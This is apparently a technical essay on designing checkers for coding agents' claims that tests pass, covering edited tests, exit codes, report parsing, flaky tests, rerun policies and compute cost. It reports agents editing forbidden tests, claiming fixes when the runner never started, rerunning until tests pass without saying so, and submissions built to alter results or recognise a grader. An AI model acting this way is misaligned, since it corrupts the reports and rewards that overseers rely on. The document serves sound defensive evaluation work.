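Editing a test is sometimes right, because the user may have asked for new behaviour that the old test forbids, or the test may have been wrong from the start. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a test from the machine-learning library scikit-learn had been altered to assert that two references to a class must differ. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion, which made it correct. Zhong and colleagues count this as cheating because the instructions forbade editing tests and told the agent to stop and report the problem. Gabor and colleagues reply that correcting a faulty test is arguably desirable. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different things, so a checker should record separately whether the agent followed its instructions and whether the test is now correct.

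A checker can start with the request. If the request is for a 4-euro charge, changing a test's expected charge from 5 to 4 is justified. The project's documentation or a later decision by its developers can also justify a changed test. The agent's own explanation can help the checker find such evidence but cannot replace it, as the Django example shows.

The next check is whether the edited test still rejects wrong answers. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) includes an invented case in which a reference test demanded two different answers, 784 and 576, for the same input, so it always failed. The right answer was 784, but somebody changed the test to accept either number. A model assigned to check the work read the test and the code, ran the test and reported a pass. It never opened the commit history, which showed that the same commit had edited the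 test file. The correct fix was to accept only 784, and even that change was for the board that owned the file to decide.

Running tests on both versions of the code can also separate outdated tests from badly written ones. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) uses this method on tests written by language models. If a test fails on both the original and the changed program, it is faulty. If it fails only on the changed program and runs the changed lines, it still checks for the old behaviour. The same method works for a project's existing tests, but it cannot show whether the user wants the old or the new behaviour.

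Some outdated tests still pass. For example, a test that checks only that a charge exists will pass even after the charge changes from 5 euros to 4. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) asked AI systems to find such tests and concluded that they have to reason about the code's meaning, because running the tests doesn't reveal them. Following direct links between code and tests missed about a third of the affected tests. A checker of test claims can ignore outdated tests that pass, since they don't make "all tests pass" false.

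For an edited test, the verdict can then follow from the evidence:

- If the request supports the edit and the edited test still rejects wrong answers, the checker uses the edited version and mentions the change in its result.
- If the edit hid a failure that the request does not justify, the claim is contradicted.
- If neither the request nor the documentation settles what the right behaviour is, the verdict is undetermined and a person has to decide.

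Agents need a way to report a wrong test without editing it. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by flagging it for a person. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory assertions, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

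## Running the tests and recording the results reliably

Even after a checker has restored the original tests and rebuilt the environment, the agent's code can interfere with the result. Python test runners such as pytest load the project's code into the same process that counts the passes. A mistake in the agent's code can therefore stop the run before any tests are counted, and hostile code could try to change the count.

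### Tests that never ran and tests that passed by accident

In one of Gao's cases, the model Devstral edited Django's `call_command`, which runs a management command by name, and used an identifier that the file never imported. The test runner calls this function at startup, so it crashed before reaching either of the two suites the agent had requested, but the agent still reported the fault as fixed.

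The right record for every test in those suites is "unknown", as in Gao's pytest case. Recording them as "failed" would make a reader look for a bug in the repair, when the cause is the missing import.

Three attempts by Qwen3-Coder at the same task also broke the start-up, though none of them claimed success. To see whether any of the four repairs would otherwise have worked, Gao started the runner with the original function and put the agent's version back just before the tests began. Both tests then ran and failed on all four versions. A pass this way would not have supported the agent's claim. When Gao planted a fault that affected only the start-up, the code passed with the swap but could not start without it.

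Faulty code can also pass because something other than the requested operation satisfies the test. For example, Qwen3-Coder's repair of Django's `flush()` passed the official test only because every write also flushed. In a stricter test, Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called `flush()`. Qwen3-Coder's repair failed this test, while Devstral's passed. The correct repairs also still passed the official test when Gao removed its call to `flush()`, probably because Python flushes an output object when it discards it.

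The checker should still record "passed" here, because the test did pass. For both models' repairs, the official test failed on the old code and passed on the agent's code and the developers' repair. No rule based only on these outcomes can distinguish the good repair from the bad one, so the checker would need a better test.

### Exit codes that go missing

Agents often shorten a test runner's output with a pipeline, which passes one command's output to the next. In `pytest | tail -5`, for example, `tail` prints only the last five lines. According to the *Pipelines* page of GNU's Bash manual, a pipeline returns the exit code of its last command unless the `pipefail` option is on. `tail` nearly always succeeds, so the shell reports success even if tests failed or pytest found none.

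In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave agents bugs to fix in pyflow, a tool that analyses Python programs. Its instruction file still named a test folder that had moved. In 64 of 80 runs with the outdated instruction, at least one test command ran no tests. Claude Code, the program running the agents, never flagged an error because the agents had piped the output through `tail` or `head`. In 19 of 40 runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first test command after the fix tested nothing. With a corrected instruction, this never happened.

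The agents usually noticed and found the right folder within a few commands, because the output showed that no tests had run. A checker that reads only the exit code would miss this. Turning on `pipefail` mostly solves the problem, but `head` stops reading early, which can make a working runner exit with an error. It is simpler to write the complete output to a file and read the runner's own exit code.

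Exit codes can mislead even without a pipeline. Gao found that a program built with Catch2 returned 1 after an unexpected exception, but 0 if it was also set to print successful assertions. A helper script from the Superpowers project could report that all tests were clean on a machine without npm, which it needed to run them.

Some checkers save the exit code but ignore it. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents spend and when they stop, describes a release test that did this. The test compared the program's output with a list of expected items and passed if nothing unexpected appeared. When the program crashed, it printed nothing, so the test passed.

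A checker should require the exit code to agree with the individual test outcomes. The grading code published in SWE-bench's *Harness API* discards a run if the exit code is non-zero but the log contains no failure or error. One reason is that the submitted code can print lines that look like passing tests. This check would miss code that faked both the log and the exit code. *SWE-Factory* excludes runs that end without a valid exit code.

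### One outcome for each test

Comparing a run with the baseline requires each test's outcome by name, so the runner's summary line is not enough. A checker can extract the outcomes from the text log or ask the runner for a structured report. The most common structured format is JUnit XML, named after a Java testing framework. It records each test's name, duration and any failure.

Text logs are easy to misread. SWE-bench originally extracted outcomes with text-matching rules for each project, about 23 lines of code on average. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description followed by "ok" on the next. The rules took the description as the name, so one required test in the benchmark was called "Regression for #9362". Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the rules in *UTBoost*, which changed the lists of required tests for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 271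 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. With the corrected lists, they found 64 wrong repairs in Lite and 79 in Verified that the benchmark had scored as passing.

The same kind of mistake can cause good work to be rejected. In one case from Guan and colleagues, an agent correctly set up Apache Lucene, a search library, and the XML report showed all 108 tests passing. The grading script was written for output from the build tool Maven, but the project used Gradle, so the script could not read the result.

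Structured reports can also be unreliable. pytest writes its XML report when the run ends, so a crash can leave no file, or an old one from an earlier run. The checker should delete any old report before it starts. The agent's code may also be able to write to the report's folder, so *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, takes each grade from the grader's own output and never from a file the agent could modify. It also stops any processes the agent left running.

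Whichever format it uses, the checker must confirm that the tests ran before checking whether they passed. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) accepts a test environment only if the test command writes an XML file containing at least one test, so a run with 4 failures and 128 passes fully meets the requirement. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), which builds coding benchmarks automatically, also checks that the runner finished, that the log names individual tests, and that the run covered everything intended instead of stopping after an error in one module.

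A language model can judge well whether a test suite ran to the end. *EnvPilot*'s model agreed with human experts on this in 451 of 460 runs. But that judgment takes only one yes-or-no answer per run, and a model that had to copy out hundreds of test names would have many more chances to make a mistake.

Incomplete runs need their own rules:

| What happened | What to record | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
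| The runner never started | Every test unknown | Try the same command on the old code |
| The runner crashed partway | Outcomes up to the crash, the rest unknown | Run the remaining tests in a new process |
| The run hit its time limit | Outcomes so far, the rest unknown | Repeat with a longer limit, on the old code too |
| The runner found no tests | An empty run, never a pass | Try the same command on the old code |
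| The exit code and the outcomes disagree | The whole run invalid | Read the full output |

SWE-bench is stricter about time limits and discards every outcome from a run that exceeds one. This is safe for a benchmark but loses evidence, because a test that failed before the limit already contradicts a claim that all tests pass. A timeout alone is weak evidence of whether the tests would pass. In another of Guan and colleagues' cases, a grading script timed out while starting a version of Maven that runs in the background, but all 10 tests passed under ordinary Maven.

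An empty run is most dangerous when a checker counts only failures. For six JavaScript projects, including the charting library Chart.js, SWE-bench treats a test as passed unless the log records a failure for it. If the browser that the tests need failed to launch, the log would contain no failures and every required test would count as passed. The grading code now checks for a sign that the suite ran and treats the run as invalid if it finds none.

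### Counting only "passed"

Cuadron and Gupta avoid this problem by counting a test as passing only if its recorded result is "passed". SWE-bench's rule is more lenient. An ordinary claim needs a rule that uses the baseline.

| Outcome after the change | Cuadron and Gupta | SWE-bench, fail-to-pass | SWE-bench, pass-to-pass | Ordinary claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
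| Expected failure | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept if the old code gave the same outcome |
| Skipped | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept if the old code skipped it for the same reason |
| Failed or error | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject, unless the report excluded it and it failed before |
| Missing | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject, unless the request justified removing it |

SWE-bench treats skipped tests differently in its two lists for good reason. A skipped fail-to-pass test provides no evidence of a repair, and according to a comment in the code, a change that made all of these tests skip would once have received full marks. A pass-to-pass test, however, may be skipped only because of the machine used for the run.

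But accepting those skips can hide damage. Suppose a test skips itself when an optional feature is unavailable, and the agent's change accidentally removes that feature. The test used to pass and now skips, so SWE-bench would record no damage, while the work would fail under Cuadron and Gupta's rule.

In an ordinary project, though, that rule would produce false alarms. Suppose three of the online shop's 40 tests need a payment database and skip when there is none. The agent accurately reports "37 passed, 3 skipped", but the strict rule would treat the three skips as failures. An agent trained on that verdict would have a reason to mock the database so that the three tests pass.

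The checker can resolve most skipped tests by comparing them with the baseline run. If the same three tests skipped on the old code because the database was missing, the checker accepts the report and notes that those tests did not run. If one of them passed on the old code but skips on the new code in the same container, the checker treats it as a failure until it finds a legitimate reason. If the checker needs to know whether the code works, it should start a database and run all 40 tests.

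### A grader that does not trust the code

Cuadron and Gupta's original check missed the 32 manipulated environments because it ran inside them. After dropping those environments, they rebuilt their grader to treat everything in the agent's container as untrusted.

1. The agent works in a container without network access. When it submits, only the folder with the repository's Git history crosses to a second container, which starts from the same image digest.
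2. The grader restores the test files from its own copies and adds the hidden tests. These are stored where only the container's administrator account can read them.
3. It runs the tests on the code the agent received and on the code it submitted, so it can tell new damage from old.
4. The submitted code runs in a disposable copy of the repository, under an account without administrator rights. The files that control pytest and Python's start-up are protected, and if a run alters any of them, every test in that run fails.
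5. A small plug-in inside the test runner collects the outcomes in memory, so there is no report file for the submitted code to overwrite.

The Git history passed between the containers can still be misleading, so the grader rejects unexpected commits and changes to Git's settings. *sudo L7* similarly ignores the repository's Git configuration when it works out what the agent changed, since those settings could hide an edit.

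Some of these rules would be too strict for ordinary work. A user may ask an agent to change the pytest settings, and a checker that failed every such run would reject a legitimate change. The checker should inspect edits to these files instead, as it does with edited tests.

The plug-in also still runs in the same process as the agent's code, so moving the record into memory makes it harder to alter but does not isolate it completely. Complete separation is possible for programs that people use from outside, such as a website or a command-line tool. The checker can run the program in one container and send it requests from another, where the agent's code never runs. Most unit tests call functions directly, so they cannot work this way.

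To test the grader, Cuadron and Gupta required the developers' own code to pass at all 20 stages of every task, then pass again in an independent repeat with no retries allowed. They also wrote 20 hostile submissions, including attempts to change tests, disguise the history and recognise the grader, and all 20 scored 0.

Five legitimate submissions had to score 1, and all did. One was the developers' solution, and one was an empty submission for a request that the existing code already satisfied. The other three left things in the agent's container that were not part of the submitted work and should not have affected the score: a stray pytest settings file, uncommitted edits, and an altered copy of pytest outside the repository. If the test had included only hostile submissions, a grader that failed all 25 submissions would have looked secure.

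Cuadron and Gupta later searched 26,355 agent sessions for signs that an agent had defeated the grader and confirmed no cases. They used 14 kinds of automatic detector and had a judge review a sample, so the search could have missed a method that nobody had thought of. They also acknowledge that no grader of this kind can rule out hard-coded answers.

### When the checker is wrong

*Who Verifies the Builder?* shows how a small mistake in a checker can block correct programs. Its experiment called test functions without the arguments they needed. The agent's final program was correct in all 15 runs, but when the checker blocked any program that failed a test, the most thorough independent verifier blocked 14 of the 15. After the researchers ran the affected tests properly, it still blocked 8, mostly because tests required behaviour that the specification left open.

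One of the agents under test had correctly identified the mistake and left its code unchanged. Its objection was easy to confirm because the same tests also failed on the reference solution. Agents' objections are worth reading, even though an agent has an interest in blaming the checker. The paper concludes that a checker should reject evidence it cannot execute instead of reporting it as a failure.

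Guan and colleagues compared a model judge with ordinary grading scripts and found that nearly a third of the disagreements between the two came from failures in the grading process, regardless of the quality of the work. The main causes were outdated packages and output that the scripts could not read, so a checker that works today can start to fail without anyone editing it.

*Bounded Loops* also reports mistakes in the opposite direction. One automated pipeline ran its tests before its type checks, which look for values of the wrong kind. A failed test step ended the job, so the type checks had never run, and the errors they would have caught had built up. Another test failed on every run because it used a file name that the program was designed to ignore, and people had stopped reading its result.

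### Testing the checker

A checker is a program, so its developers can test it on submissions for which they already know the right answer. For the online shop, a short set would be:

| Submission | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The last version that passed on the CI server | 40 passes, confirmed |
| The same version with one fault planted in the pricing code | The pricing test fails by name, contradicted |
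| The same version with an import error that stops the runner | All tests unknown, contradicted because the old code starts |
| The right code, with the checker pointed at an empty folder | No tests found, undetermined |
| The right code, with a time limit of one second | Remaining tests unknown, undetermined |
| The right code without a payment database | 37 passes and 3 skips, matching the baseline |
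| The right code with a stray file outside the repository | 40 passes, confirmed |

The developers should compare every test's name and outcome with what they expect, because a checker can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a checker that always crashed and recorded the crash as "contradicted" would get the second and third rows right. *Bounded Loops* repaired its useless release test in the same way, by confirming that the test now fails on a deliberately broken program.

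The set takes little time to run, so the developers can repeat it after every change to the checker, the container image or the test runner, and add a case whenever they find a new mistake. Patterns in real results can expose other faults. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) examined eight agents on SWE-bench and found three tasks that all eight failed for the same reason. In one, from the astronomy library Astropy, every agent passed all the tests but the benchmark marked the task as unresolved. The other two failed during test setup or collection. When every agent fails a task in the same way, the checker is the first thing to examine.

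## Telling a false claim from an unreliable test

The online shop's agent reports that all 40 tests pass. A checker with a sound set-up reruns them and gets 39 passes and one failure, then runs them again and gets 40 passes. Nothing in the repository changed between the two runs, so the test that failed is flaky. If the checker had stopped after the first run, it would have marked a true claim as false. But a checker that reruns until everything passes will sometimes accept broken code.

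### Why one test gives two results

Timing is a common cause of unreliable tests. *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (Rafi, Sumon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the Java library Apache Commons Collections that saves an empty settings file in two ways and checks that the outputs are identical. Both outputs include the current time to the second, so the test passes if both saves happen within the same second and fails otherwise. When Rafi and colleagues inserted a two-second pause between the saves, the test failed every time.

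Other tests depend on the order in which they run. For example, if one of the shop's tests switches the currency to dollars and never switches it back, a test that expects a charge in euros passes if it runs before that test and fails if it runs after. Some tests pass the first time and fail the second time in the same process because the first run left behind a file or a changed variable. Repeating the suite inside one process would make these tests look broken, so every repeat needs a new process and a fresh copy of the code.

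A test that contacts a website can fail because the network is down, and a test that uses random numbers can fail because of the values it happens to draw. Leal, Silva and Teixeira (2026), in *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*, describe a test that starts an optimisation program from random points and requires it to find the best possible answer. It failed in 5 of 100 ordinary runs. They also cite a study of 22,352 Python projects in which 59% of the flaky tests depended on the order in which tests ran and 28% on infrastructure.

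A busy machine can cause test failures that the agent never saw. One test in Leal and colleagues' study sends two web requests and immediately checks that a recording program has captured both. It passed all 100 ordinary runs but failed 51 of 100 when other programs competed for the processor and memory. A checker that runs many containers on one machine may create the same conditions.

Agents' own tests may be less reliable than people's. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) used a program to find risky patterns in test code, which flagged agents' tests at a rate of 0.435, compared with 0.301 for people's. Agents were more careless with random values and files. A flag is only a warning, though, and reading the code often isn't enough to confirm that a test is unreliable. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 tests that had both passed and failed on the same commit. The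 test code and the CI log explained 42% of them, and the rest needed more evidence from running them.

### How often correct code fails by accident

A test that fails by accident with probability p passes with probability 1 − p. If a suite has n such tests and they fail independently, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one therefore fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose five of the shop's 40 tests each fail in 1% of runs. All five pass in 0.99^5, or 95.1%, of runs, so correct code fails the suite in the other 4.9% of runs. With 50 such tests, correct code would fail in 39.5% of runs.

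Real flaky tests differ in how often they fail. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the test suite of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. They found 62 flaky tests among about 27,000. The median flaky test failed in 9 of 10,000 runs, but 13 of the 62 failed in more than a tenth of runs. When the rates differ, the chance that every test passes is the product of the tests' pass rates, so a single test that fails in 30% of runs causes more accidental failures than the shop's five together.

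### What a failing rerun proves

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a claim is false once its rerun has failed, which is the share of failing claims that are false. Suppose a false claim fails every rerun. If f is the share of all claims that are false (say 2%) and a is the chance that correct code fails a rerun (say 4.9%), the chance that a claim is false after k failing reruns is f / (f + (1 − f) × a^k).

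It is easier to follow with 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false and 9,800 are true:

| Failing reruns in a row | False claims | True claims | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| 1 | 200 | 480 | 29% |
| 2 | 200 | 24 | 89% |
| 3 | 200 | 1 | 99% |

After one failing rerun, the claim is still more likely to be true than false, but this depends heavily on how common false claims are. If 10% of claims were false, one failure would raise the chance that a claim is false to 69%. If only 0.2% were false, one failure would raise it to 4%. A checker that has no estimate of this rate cannot work out how likely a claim is to be false after one failure.

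Comparing the names of the tests that failed in each run helps distinguish a false claim from an unreliable test. When a true claim fails twice by chance, a different test has usually failed each time. The chance that the same one of the shop's five flaky tests fails in both runs is only about 0.05%, so counting only repeat failures of the same test leaves 5 true claims instead of 24. A claim that fails this way is about 98% likely to be false, provided that a real fault always breaks the same test.

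### When failures are not independent

These calculations assume that runs are independent. A difference between the agent's environment and the checker's breaks this assumption because it causes the same failure every time. Suppose 1% of the true claims, or 98 of them, fail for this reason. After three failing reruns, 200 false claims and 99 true ones remain, so the chance that a remaining claim is false is 67%, and further reruns barely change it. Only a different kind of check helps, such as a baseline run in the same container.

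An order-dependent test that fails also keeps failing as long as the order stays the same. If the shop's agent adds the test that switches the currency to dollars, the euro test that runs after it fails every time, although the euro test passes in the baseline and when run alone. The suite fails for everyone who runs it in the project's usual order, so the failure contradicts the claim. If the checker's runner had shuffled the tests, the failure would be weaker evidence against the claim, and the checker should rerun the suite in the usual order.

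Flaky tests also fail in groups. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects, using records of 10,000 runs per project, and grouped the tests that tended to fail in the same runs. It found that 75% of the flaky tests belonged to a group, and the average group had 13.5 tests. The main causes were network problems and unstable outside services.

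If the shop's five flaky tests all fail only when one payment service is down, and it is down 1% of the time, correct code fails in 1% of runs instead of the 4.9% expected if the tests failed independently. But a rerun a minute later will probably hit the same outage, so a second failure adds little evidence that the code is broken. Running the old code at the same time as the new code helps, because an outage would make the tests fail on both.

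### Results from real reruns

The largest set of figures comes from GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected nearly 4.9 million builds, or runs of a project's automated checks, from 1,960 Java projects. They excluded reruns that had only been waiting for a maintainer's approval, which left 52,610 rerun builds. Of these, 35,634 (68%) changed outcome although the code had not changed.

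That does not mean that 68% of all failures are accidental, because developers reran only about 1% of builds and presumably chose those whose failures looked suspicious. The number of reruns needed is more useful to a checker. Of the 35,634 builds, 10,406 (29%) needed more than one rerun before the outcome changed, and a few needed 20. If each rerun had been independent, with a 4.9% chance of failing, only about 5% would have needed a second. Some causes, such as an expired access token or a missing package, lasted until somebody fixed them.

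Ge and Zhang also reran failed jobs (the separate steps of a build) up to ten times. They found that 99% of flaky jobs passed within five reruns. They inspected 50 jobs that had failed all ten reruns and judged four to be flaky anyway.

Flakiness also differs between machines. Leal and colleagues took 137 Python tests that earlier researchers had found to be flaky and ran each 100 times normally and 100 times under artificial load. Only 62 both passed and failed on their machine, while 61 never failed. Part of the difference may be because they ran each test alone, which can't reveal flakiness caused by other tests. A checker may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure the agent saw, and a list of flaky tests from one machine may be a poor guide to another.

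Careful preparation removes most accidental test failures. In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, 60 of 4,787 new failures (1.3%) included a test that passed when they reran it. They had already screened out unstable tests and cut the containers off from the network, so the share is probably higher in ordinary projects.

Reruns can mislead even when they all agree. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran 1,929 recorded evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies its own program. They reran each evaluation six times, three of those times with only a quarter of a processor. In 23 cases all six reruns disagreed with the recorded verdict, but seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine.

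### Choosing what to rerun

Rerunning only the failed tests is the most common policy and takes the least compute. It clears many accidental failures, but an immediate rerun often happens under the same conditions as the first run. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a finding that the rerun feature of the build tool Maven could confirm only 23% of flaky failures as flaky. Running a failed test alone also hides any dependence on test order, so the checker should repeat the whole suite at least once.

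A single baseline run can miss a flaky failure, so the checker should run the tests as many times on the old code as on the new code and compare the failure rates. Tests that the agent added have no baseline, so the checker should run them repeatedly on the new code.

**One option is to exclude known flaky tests.** Builders of training tasks can drop tasks with flaky tests because they have plenty of others. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) ran candidate tasks three times and discarded those with inconsistent results, which removed 6.8% of one collection and 9.4% of another. This filter misses most tests that fail rarely, since a test that fails in 1% of runs has only a 3% chance of failing at least once in three.

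In a working project, a flaky test can still detect a fault, so excluding flaky tests discards evidence. *230,439 Test Failures Later* cites a nine-month analysis of Google's Chromium browser in which ignoring every failure of a flaky test would have missed 76% of the real faults. A checker should therefore examine how a flaky test failed before dismissing the failure.

Requiring repeated runs to agree prevents a checker from picking the run it prefers, but it leaves more claims undetermined. Ding and colleagues required agreement when they tested whether a grader without network access rejects good work. They counted a rejection only if the work failed all three runs without the network and passed all three once they had supplied the packages it needed. In a follow-up, one reference solution failed one of its three control runs. Because they had fixed their rules in advance, they did not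 repeat the run or drop the task, and they reported the follow-up as inconclusive.

Whichever policy the checker uses, it should store the number of runs with the verdict. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) points out that a failure counts as flaky only if it disappears within the permitted number of reruns. A failure labeled "real" after two reruns can therefore be relabeled "flaky" after five.

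### Faults that pass by luck

Some faults make a test fail only some of the time. Suppose the shop's agent stores the current basket in a variable that all customers share. When two orders arrive together, one basket overwrites the other, and a test of simultaneous orders that never failed on the old code now fails in half of its runs.

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) gives the chance that a test that has just failed will pass at least once in the next n runs as 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the chance of a pass. For the shop's test, q is 50%, so three reruns produce at least one pass 87.5% of the time. If the checker accepts any pass, it will usually accept the fault. In one of Ding and colleagues' cases, a change that the benchmark had officially rejected passed one run and failed all the others, with the same configuration each time.

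The policies can be compared on the earlier 10,000 claims. Suppose that 20 of the 200 false claims involve faults that appear in half of the runs and the other 180 always fail. On average, the results would be:

| Policy | True claims marked false | Intermittent faults accepted (of 20) | Claims left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run decides | 480 | 10 | 0 |
| Up to three runs, and any pass confirms | 1 | 17.5 | 0 |
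| Accept a first pass; after a failure, two more runs must also fail to contradict | 1 | 10 | 487 |
| Always three runs, and all must agree | 1 | 2.5 | 1,385 |

Rerunning until the suite passes removes nearly all the false alarms but accepts the most faults. The last policy accepts the fewest faults but leaves about one claim in seven unresolved, and nearly all of those claims are true.

The checker can resolve them by running the failing test many times on both versions. Twenty runs are enough for the basket fault, because a test that fails half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 times in a row. Rarer faults need more runs. Kim and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure as ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that a single run fails. Their formula gives 59 runs for a test that fails 5% of the time and 299 for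 one that fails 1% of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that these figures are too low if failures come in clusters.

For rare failures, the project's CI history is usually a better source than more reruns. Knowing whether the failing test ran any of the changed code also helps. Leal and colleagues describe DeFlaker, a tool that flags a failure as probably flaky if the test ran no code that had changed since it last passed. On 96 Java projects, DeFlaker's false-alarm rate was 1.5%. A changed package or settings file can still break a test that runs none of the edited code, so the checker should look at those files too.

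### From results to a verdict

In one workable procedure, the checker first runs the suite once. If the suite passes, the checker accepts the claim, or repeats the run if the work is important enough. If a test fails, the checker reruns the whole suite on the old and new code at about the same time, then runs the failing test alone 20 times on each version. The checker should choose the number of runs before the first one so that nobody can stop at a convenient result.

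| New code | Old code | Verdict on "all tests pass" |
|---|---|---|
| Every test passes in the first run | Not needed | Confirmed |
| The same test fails every time | Passes every time | Contradicted, once the checker has ruled out a package missing from its own set-up |
| The same test fails every time | Fails every time | Contradicted if the failure is known to predate the change and the report did not exclude it; undetermined if the old code is known to pass elsewhere |
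| A test fails sometimes | Fails about as often, with the same error | Confirmed, with the flaky test named |
| A test fails often but not always | Never fails | Contradicted, with a note that the agent's own run may have passed |
| A test fails once and then passes every time | Never fails | Confirmed with a note if the project's history shows the same failure; otherwise undetermined |
| A test that the agent added fails sometimes | Did not exist | Contradicted, because the unreliable test is part of the delivered work |
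| A test fails in the full suite but passes alone | Passes in the full suite | Contradicted if the checker used the project's usual order; otherwise repeat in that order |
| Many tests fail together, then pass | Fail together at the same time | Undetermined; repeat when the outside service or machine has recovered |

An agent may have described its own run truthfully even if an intermittent failure contradicts its claim. But if its log shows that the same test failed earlier and the agent reran it until it passed, the agent had reason to doubt the result and should have mentioned the failure.

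## What reruns cost and how to run fewer tests

Each rerun of a test suite uses more compute, and a trainer may have thousands of claims to check in a day. *The Verification Horizon* treats low cost at training scale as a precondition for any reward signal. A checker can save compute by running fewer tests, reusing old results or checking only a sample of claims, but most of these methods let some false claims through.

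### The cost of a full check

The processor time that reruns take is:

core-hours = claims × repeats × suite time in hours × cores + start-up

A core is the part of a processor that runs a program, and most machines have several. Start-up covers creating the container, copying the code into it and starting any database the tests use.

Suppose a trainer collects 10,000 episodes, or attempts at a task, and each ends with the claim that all tests pass. The suite takes 6 minutes on 4 cores, which is 0.4 core-hours. Checking every claim once takes 4,000 core-hours, and checking each three times takes 12,000. Repeating only the failed runs takes much less compute. At the rates used earlier for false claims (2%) and accidental failures (4.9%), about 680 claims fail their first rerun, and running each of those twice more adds 544 core-hours to the initial 4,000.

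The checker can save more by running selected tests for every claim and the full suite for a random 20% of claims. If the selected tests take 15% of the suite's time, they use 600 core-hours. The 2,000 full runs use another 800, for a total of 1,400, about a third of the original compute time. Skipping the selected tests for the 2,000 claims that get a full run would save another 120.

Start-up reduces this saving because a short run needs a container just as a full run does. If each container takes 30 seconds to start on 4 cores, the 10,000 full runs use 4,333 core-hours and the plan with short runs uses 1,800, so the saving falls from 65% to 58%. A trainer who already starts a container to run hidden tests can avoid a second start-up by running the visible suite there too, on a fresh copy of the code.

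Attempts at the same task share the same old code, so each task needs only one baseline run. If the 10,000 episodes are eight attempts at each of 1,250 tasks, the baseline runs take 500 core-hours in total, and the checker can reuse the results in later rounds of training.

### What checks cost in practice

Cuadron and Gupta estimate that one hidden check in their benchmark costs about $0.001. The median check takes 16 to 17 seconds, and they assume it uses 4 cores at $0.05 per core-hour. The estimate leaves out starting containers, idle machines, storage, network traffic, and writing and maintaining the tests. Their projects are also small, with a median of 1,232 lines of code at the start. They dropped two series of requests because checking them took more than 1,800 seconds.

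The agents' work cost far more than the checks. For the five models whose usage Cuadron and Gupta priced, a series of 20 requests cost between $9 and $22 on average, while 20 checks cost about two cents. Even with the hypothetical 6-minute suite, checking 10,000 claims would cost $200 at the same hourly rate. At Cuadron and Gupta's prices, the agents' work on 10,000 requests would cost roughly $4,500 to $11,000, so the reruns would add 2% to 4%.

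Larger projects have slower suites. Together AI, which helped train the coding agent DeepSWE in 2025, ran only a sample of each task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests and stopped them after 5 minutes, compared with the 30 minutes allowed in SWE-bench's official evaluation. An attempt that failed a test or timed out scored zero, so correct code could score zero if it ran too slowly.

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a much slower suite at T-Technologies, a company with more than 40,000 code repositories. The suite tests the screens of a mobile app and takes 202 minutes. The company runs the full suite only at night, on all of the day's changes together.

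| Time per run | Where it comes from | Core-hours for 10,000 claims on 4 cores | Price at $0.05 per core-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | Cuadron and Gupta's median check | 189 | $9 |
| 5 minutes | Together AI's limit | 3,333 | $167 |
| 30 minutes | SWE-bench's limit | 20,000 | $1,000 |
| 202 minutes | T-Technologies' full suite | 134,667 | $6,733 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the company runs its tests on many simulated phones at once.

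A few slow projects can account for most of the computing time. Ge and Zhang found that GitHub Actions builds that developers did not rerun took a median of about 2 minutes of computing time but a mean of about 18 minutes. These times can include compiling and other checks as well as tests. Still, a checker that covers many projects should start by running fewer tests from its slowest suites and run the others in full.

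Time and infrastructure are often bigger constraints than money. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure usually waits for the scores before it updates the model, which may leave expensive hardware idle. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-World* that storing and distributing a separate container image for each task is also a burden, and that repeatedly starting containers often destabilises training.

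### Selecting tests by recorded dependencies

A checker can skip the tests that a change could not have affected. Programmers call a selection safe if it never leaves out a test whose result the change could alter. One way to aim for this is to record which files each test uses:

1. Run the full suite on the old code and list the files that each test loads.
2. Compare the old and new code to find the files that changed.
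3. Run every test that uses a changed file, along with every new test and every test without a record.

If the shop's agent edits only the pricing code, the checker runs the tests that load that code and skips the newsletter tests. The checker itself has to record which tests load which code, because an agent that could edit those records could remove a failing test from the selection.

Vasic, Parvez and colleagues tested this method on programs for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, in *File-Level vs. Module-Level Regression Test Selection for .NET* (2017). It cut testing time by 44% on open-source projects and by 65% on a Microsoft project. The 65% was in addition to the savings from the Microsoft project's build system, which already skipped the tests of unchanged modules.

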